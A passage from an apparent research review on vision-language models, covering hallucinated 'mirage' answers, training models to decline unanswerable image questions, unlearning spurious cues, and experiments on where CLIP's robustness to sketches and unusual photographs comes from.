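The visual information does reach the model in at least some of the failures. Vo and colleagues report that a simple classifier trained on the vision encoder's output was 95.26% accurate at counting legs, although such a classifier could in principle respond to traces of the editing instead of the legs. Alzahrani and colleagues also found that Qwen3-VL 8B's attention to the altered parts was 35% higher when it counted correctly than when it was wrong. Increasing the attention to those parts raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across 14 open models. This gain is modest,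 given that the researchers supplied the location of the parts and picked the best of 12 settings for each model.

The error can also begin with the picture rather than the question. If the question only mentions "this animal", a model has to recognise a bird in the image before it can give the usual number of legs for birds. Replacing names such as "parrot" with "animal" in *CounterCount*'s questions hardly changed the results, which fits this account. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds of their altered pictures, average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%. These failures therefore go beyond a strict language prior, since the model recognises the object and then recalls a fact about it instead of checking the detail.

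Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose in *Mirage Probes* that mirages take two forms, one in which the model answers from the text alone and one in which it forms an internal representation of a picture that isn't there. They trained classifiers on the activations of two chat models to detect responses that were nearly the same with and without the image. The best classifiers were 96–97% accurate on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions whose text contains few clues to the answer, and 71–76% accurate on MedXpertQA, whose text contains more. The two forms remain a hypothesis that the researchers did not test by intervening in the model. Their labels are also imperfect, because a model can use the image and still give the answer it would have guessed without it.

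### Training models to decline or to unlearn a cue

Ahmed and colleagues' remedy is to include the missing cases in training. They first adjusted the part that connects the encoder to the language model, so that it could match questions with the right images. They then showed the model each of 3,000 questions with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong image of a different kind. The model had to answer in the first case and decline in the others. The table gives the average of four training runs with Qwen2.5-VL 7B:

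| Image supplied | Type of error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Answers as if it were the right image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, different kind | Answers as if it were the right image | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same kind | Answers as if it were the right image | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right | Declines to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

An automatic judge produced these rates, and the true rates are probably lower because human reviewers agreed with only about 60% of the mirages it flagged. The main drawback is in the last row, and it varied from 3.5% to 25.0% between runs of the same recipe. The trained model detects blank pictures but often still can't tell whether an X-ray is the one the question is about. Training the model to refuse wasn't enough by itself, since the mirage rate was still 77% after training on unanswerable questions about the right images.

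Another approach is unlearning, which trains a model to make unwanted answers less likely while preserving wanted ones. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to objects and their usual surroundings. Its most successful version trains the model to keep reporting an object pictured without its usual context, and makes it less likely to report the object when the picture shows the context without it. When the researchers cut objects out of pictures and left the background, the share of answers reporting the missing object fell from 61% before unlearning to 21% after.

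The results are not yet reliable enough to show how much unlearning adds. The paper reports two different accuracies for LLaVA 1.6 7B on a benchmark of spurious cues after this version of unlearning, 71.9% in one place and 78.3% in another. On Waterbirds, unlearning raised the worst-group accuracy of CLIP's ResNet-50 from 44.9% to 79.6%, but ordinary fine-tuning on data derived from the same benchmark reached 77.1%.

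## Does CLIP's robustness come from language or from its training data?

Controlled experiments suggest that CLIP's robustness comes mostly from its training data. When researchers trained models on the same images, those trained with captions were no more robust on the standard tests than those trained with labels. CLIP does well on drawings largely because it trained on millions of them. Language still helps indirectly, because captions let developers train on varied web images that nobody has labelled. Detailed captions may also help directly, but the evidence is mostly theoretical.

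### Effective robustness

A model that is more accurate on ordinary photographs usually does better on unusual images too. Researchers correct for this with effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted images beyond what accuracy on ordinary ImageNet predicts. They fit a curve β to many ImageNet-trained models that predicts accuracy on the shifted images from accuracy on ImageNet. The effective robustness of a new model *f* is then

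$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

For example, ImageNet-trained models with 68% accuracy on ImageNet get only about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches. A CLIP model with the same ImageNet accuracy and 45% on the sketches has an effective robustness of about 31 points.

OpenAI's ViT-B/32 scores 63.4% on ImageNet and 42.3% on the sketches, three times what the curve predicts for a slightly more accurate ImageNet model. It also scores 69.2% on ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as paintings and sculptures, and 44.1% on ObjectNet, which has household objects in unusual positions and settings. (These scores aren't comparable with one another, because ImageNet-R and ObjectNet cover only some of ImageNet's classes.)

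Mixing random guesses into CLIP's answers can raise its effective robustness. Random guesses are equally accurate on original and shifted images, so they narrow the gap between CLIP's accuracy on the two sets. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, found that changing the prompts had the same effect. In over a hundred experiments with different templates and class names, effective robustness rose only where accuracy fell, so prompts don't explain CLIP's advantage.

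### The same images with captions and with labels

Fang and colleagues also considered the size of the training set, its mix of images, the contrastive loss and the captions as possible causes of CLIP's robustness. Earlier work had ruled out size, since training on a random subset of the data lowers accuracy but not effective robustness. The contrastive loss alone isn't enough, because image-only contrastive methods trained on ImageNet showed little or no effective robustness.

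To test the effect of captions, the team recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images. They trained a ResNet-50 version of CLIP on these image-text pairs, then trained an ordinary classifier with the same image encoder on the same images and ImageNet's labels. On most of the shifted test sets, the two kinds of model followed the same trend, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

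The captions also made the model less accurate. It reached 31.5% on ImageNet, compared with 48.7% for the classifier. Replacing the captions with template sentences containing the class name raised accuracy to 50.5%. Flickr captions can describe the pictured object poorly, as when a photo of a payphone is captioned "A Phone Call at Night". Starting from OpenAI's text encoder, already trained on 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

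In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images that does make CLIP more robust. They took a model trained on the images alone and fine-tuned it as a classifier, using labels they got by searching the captions for the names of ImageNet classes. This search labeled 11% of the images. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, while a CLIP model trained on all the captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. A model can therefore get nearly the same robustness without a text encoder. It still needed captions as an easy source of labels, which is the indirect role that Fang and colleagues assign to language.

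A later comparison supports this, although it is a weaker test. Liu and colleagues trained CLIP and the image-only method DINO on the same 10 million images, then tested both encoders on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. CLIP scored 53.0% and DINO 53.5%. Captions made a much bigger difference to fine distinctions, with CLIP scoring 74.7% to DINO's 54.1% on car models and 52.3% to 43.0% on bird species. But ImageNetV2 differs only mildly from the original test set, and the team fitted classifiers to both encoders using labelled images. Training on labels tends to reduce CLIP's robustness, so it could have hidden an advantage of zero-shot classification.

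### Language added to ordinary labels

Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, kept the images and labels fixed and added help from a frozen language model. In the explicit version, the model learned to make images of two classes about as similar as the language model's embeddings of the class descriptions. In the implicit version, the image features passed through a block taken from a language model before they reached the classifier. The table shows accuracy on renditions and on two groups that break the usual correlation:

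| Test | Labels only | Explicit guidance | Implicit guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 10.6% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Waterbirds on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |
| Women without blond hair, in a skewed version of CelebA | 27.7% | 47.7% | 53.8% |

Both versions helped, but on Waterbirds the models still misclassified about four in five waterbirds on land. The gain on renditions may not be effective robustness, because explicit guidance also raised accuracy on ordinary test images by 7 points. It is also unclear how much of the implicit version's gain comes from language, since that version never receives a description of the classes. The models were small, and the explicit version used one description per class, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of captions written for individual images.

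### Different sources of web data

Captions alone do not explain CLIP's robustness, which also depends on where the captioned images come from. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP models on six collections of 5 to 15 million image-caption pairs and found that robustness varied widely. Models trained on images from Shutterstock, a stock-photo site, did best on sketches. Those trained on RedCaps, which comes from Reddit, were the most robust on ObjectNet. The Wikipedia collection was not consistently better than less carefully curated ones.

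A model trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION had effective robustness between the levels for the two sources alone. Using all 30 million pairs gave the same result, and changing the proportions moved effective robustness smoothly from one level to the other. Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models had almost the same effect as mixing their training data. Adding a second source can therefore make a model less robust on a particular test, even with more varied training data.

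These results show that the choice of data matters, but they don't separate the effect of the images from the effect of the text, because stock-photo captions differ from Reddit titles as much as stock photos differ from Reddit images.

### Copies of the test images

CLIP might also do well on sketches because its training data contains the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised 69% of the sketches that had duplicates in its training data, but only 35% of those with no close match.

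The team then removed LAION images until the remaining data was no more similar to the test images than ImageNet's training set is, and trained again. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image, measured by the cosine similarity of CLIP's embeddings, and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one.

For the sketches, this meant deleting 8.3 million of about 200 million images. Accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still far above the 14% expected of an ImageNet-trained model. The close matches therefore accounted for about 5 of the roughly 36 points of effective robustness. Removing close matches to six test sets at once lowered accuracy on sketches only slightly further, to 44.1%, and left accuracy on ObjectNet unchanged at about 44%.

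### Drawings in the training data

Deleting close matches to the test images leaves other drawings in place. If the test contains a sketch of a dog, the method removes similar sketches of dogs but keeps sketches of cats and chairs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimated that at least 6.4% of the 187 million images left after the earlier study's deletions, or about 12 million, were renditions. The figure for ImageNet's training set is 0.4%.

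For the new study, they labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of these to train classifiers that sorted the rest. They set a strict threshold that discarded many usable images but kept errors to about 2% on their validation images. This produced a set of 57 million natural photographs and a set of 16 million renditions. They also removed photographs from the rendition tests and renditions from the photograph tests. The table shows the average accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32 models, each trained on 57 million images:

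| Training images | Natural photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, but accuracy on photographs did not. The photograph-only set also lacked the random sample's ambiguous images, such as collages and pictures that consist mainly of text, but their absence can't be the main cause of the loss, because replacing some photographs with clear renditions was enough to restore the lost accuracy. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, which suggests that adding more photographs alone won't close the gap.

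The two studies are compatible. CLIP can recognise a sketch without having seen a similar one in training, as long as it has seen many drawings of some kind. Neither study establishes whether sketches of cats and photographs of dogs are enough for a model to recognise a sketched dog. Photographs help a little, since models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

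CLIP's robustness to unusual photographs has a different source from its robustness to drawings. On average across ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A (photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them), the model trained only on photographs had the same effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore traced only CLIP's advantage on drawings to a specific part of the data. The accuracy drops on CounterAnimal show that its advantage on unusual photographs is also limited.

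### How captions could separate an object from its background

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, dispute the conclusion that only the images matter, proving that captions can help under certain conditions. Their first model closely resembles the one that Wang and colleagues used to argue that contrastive training learns backgrounds. The object again gets a weight of $1+\sigma_o^2$, but the background gets only $2p-1$, where *p* is the probability that it matches the class in training. Xue and colleagues assume that the object varies much more than the background, as when cows differ in shape and colour while grass is mostly plain green. The object's weight grows with its variation because the model has to match each cow with its own caption rather than another cow's. A classifier doesn't need to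 tell cows apart, so it relies more on the grass, which is more consistent.

With $\sigma_o = 1$ and a background that almost always matches the class in training, CLIP is right about 69% of the time when the background points to the wrong class, compared with at most a third of the time for the classifier.

The two papers reach different conclusions because they assume different background strengths. In Xue and colleagues' model, the average background feature is only as strong as the average object feature, so its weight can't exceed 1 and the object always counts for more. Wang and colleagues allow a stronger background, which can outweigh the object. The mathematics doesn't determine which case applies to real photographs.

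The advantage also depends on what the captions describe. If the animal is labeled only "cow", with no description of the individual animal, accuracy falls from 69% to 50%, no better than guessing. Describing variations in the grass makes no difference.

The second mechanism involves objects from other classes. Photographs of trees mostly show green leaves, but a photograph of a wolf may have bare trees behind it. If the caption mentions the trees, a model trained on the caption can learn that trees needn't be green, whereas a classifier receives only the label "wolf". In this second model, accuracy jumps from at most 50% to 100% once captions mention such extra features often enough.

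Xue and colleagues found some experimental evidence that language contributes to CLIP's robustness. On coloured digits, describing the digit in detail improved robustness, but describing the colour in detail did not. With real photographs and captions, CLIP had higher effective robustness than a classifier, and replacing the captions with class names reduced it. But for these comparisons they trained only a small network on top of frozen, pretrained encoders. CLIP was also less accurate than the classifier on ordinary images, so the two were about equally accurate on the shifted images.

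The theory may be compatible with the experiment on Flickr captions. Those captions name the class 94% of the time but may seldom describe the object or its surroundings, and the theory predicts little benefit from such text. Web captions in general leave out much of what is visible, so the theorems' conditions may rarely hold. A direct test would use one large set of images to train three models, one with labels, one with web captions and one with detailed descriptions, then compare their effective robustness.

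### Rare classes

Captions and contrastive training have a clearer benefit when some classes are much rarer than others, as in web data, which is extremely unbalanced. The frequency of a class in the training data predicts CLIP's accuracy on that class less well than it predicts a supervised classifier's. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues traced part of this difference to the number of classes each image is compared with during training. A supervised classifier compares every image with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, whereas CLIP compares it only with the captions in its batch. A batch of 1,024 from the Flickr-captioned images covers about 600 classes, so a rare class competes with fewer common ones at each step.

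This effect doesn't require language. When the researchers gave a supervised classifier a random subset of the classes at each step, its predictions became about as balanced as those of a CLIP model trained on template sentences. More descriptive captions made CLIP's accuracy depend even less on class frequency.

Learning about very rare classes also required outside knowledge. In one test, Wen and colleagues removed all training images of some classes. A CLIP model trained from scratch failed on those classes, but one that used OpenAI's trained text encoder could recognise some of them. A supervised classifier did about as well when it used the same encoder's class embeddings and random subsets of classes. These results don't measure robustness to shifted images. A rare group such as waterbirds on land poses a similar problem, but they did not test whether the same mechanism helps there.

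### Labels in words and labels learned from images

A user of CLIP can describe each class in a sentence or train a linear classifier on the image embeddings. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) compares the errors of these two approaches. Both use the same image encoder, so the comparison covers only the final classification step, not how the encoder learned.

The team first searched for errors that the sentences cause. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each class token as a combination of at most 64 components out of 30,000. They estimated how much a component contributes to an answer from the drop in cosine similarity if it were switched off:

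$$R_j = s - s_{(a_j=0)} \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_j}$$

where *s* is the similarity between the image and the label, and $a_j$ is the component's activation. They then looked for images from other classes that scored highly with a label. If a component contributed over three standard deviations more to these scores than it usually did for true members of the class, they inspected it by hand.

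They found over 220 failure cases. The largest groups were 78 compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat", and 76 ambiguous words, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. Another 57 involved spurious visual cues, and 21 involved text in the image. The sentences were better than the linear classifiers at telling true members of a class from images with a spurious visual cue, but worse in the other three groups.

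How the researchers chose the cases affects both results. They found the language and text errors by looking for images on which the sentences failed, which puts the sentences at a disadvantage. The spurious cues included 50 that an earlier study had found in ImageNet, which puts classifiers trained on ImageNet at a disadvantage.

Rewording the labels provides a further check. The table shows the change in AUC for telling true images from misleading ones:

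| Type of failure | Prompt templates | Longer class descriptions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | +0.020 | +0.135 | +0.151 |
| Compound nouns | −0.001 | +0.060 | +0.055 |
| Text in the image | +0.063 | +0.068 | +0.117 |
| Spurious visual cues | −0.002 | −0.001 | −0.005 |

Better wording can correct a poor description of the class, but it did nothing for spurious visual cues.

Dreyer and colleagues also showed that a classifier can learn to use a harmless feature of the embedding as a shortcut. They trained a melanoma classifier on WhyLesionCLIP embeddings, and it learned to treat a red tint as evidence against the disease. Adding red to the images lowered its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised its accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. When the team randomly varied the embeddings along the "red" direction during training, the tint lowered accuracy on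 melanomas by only about 5 points.
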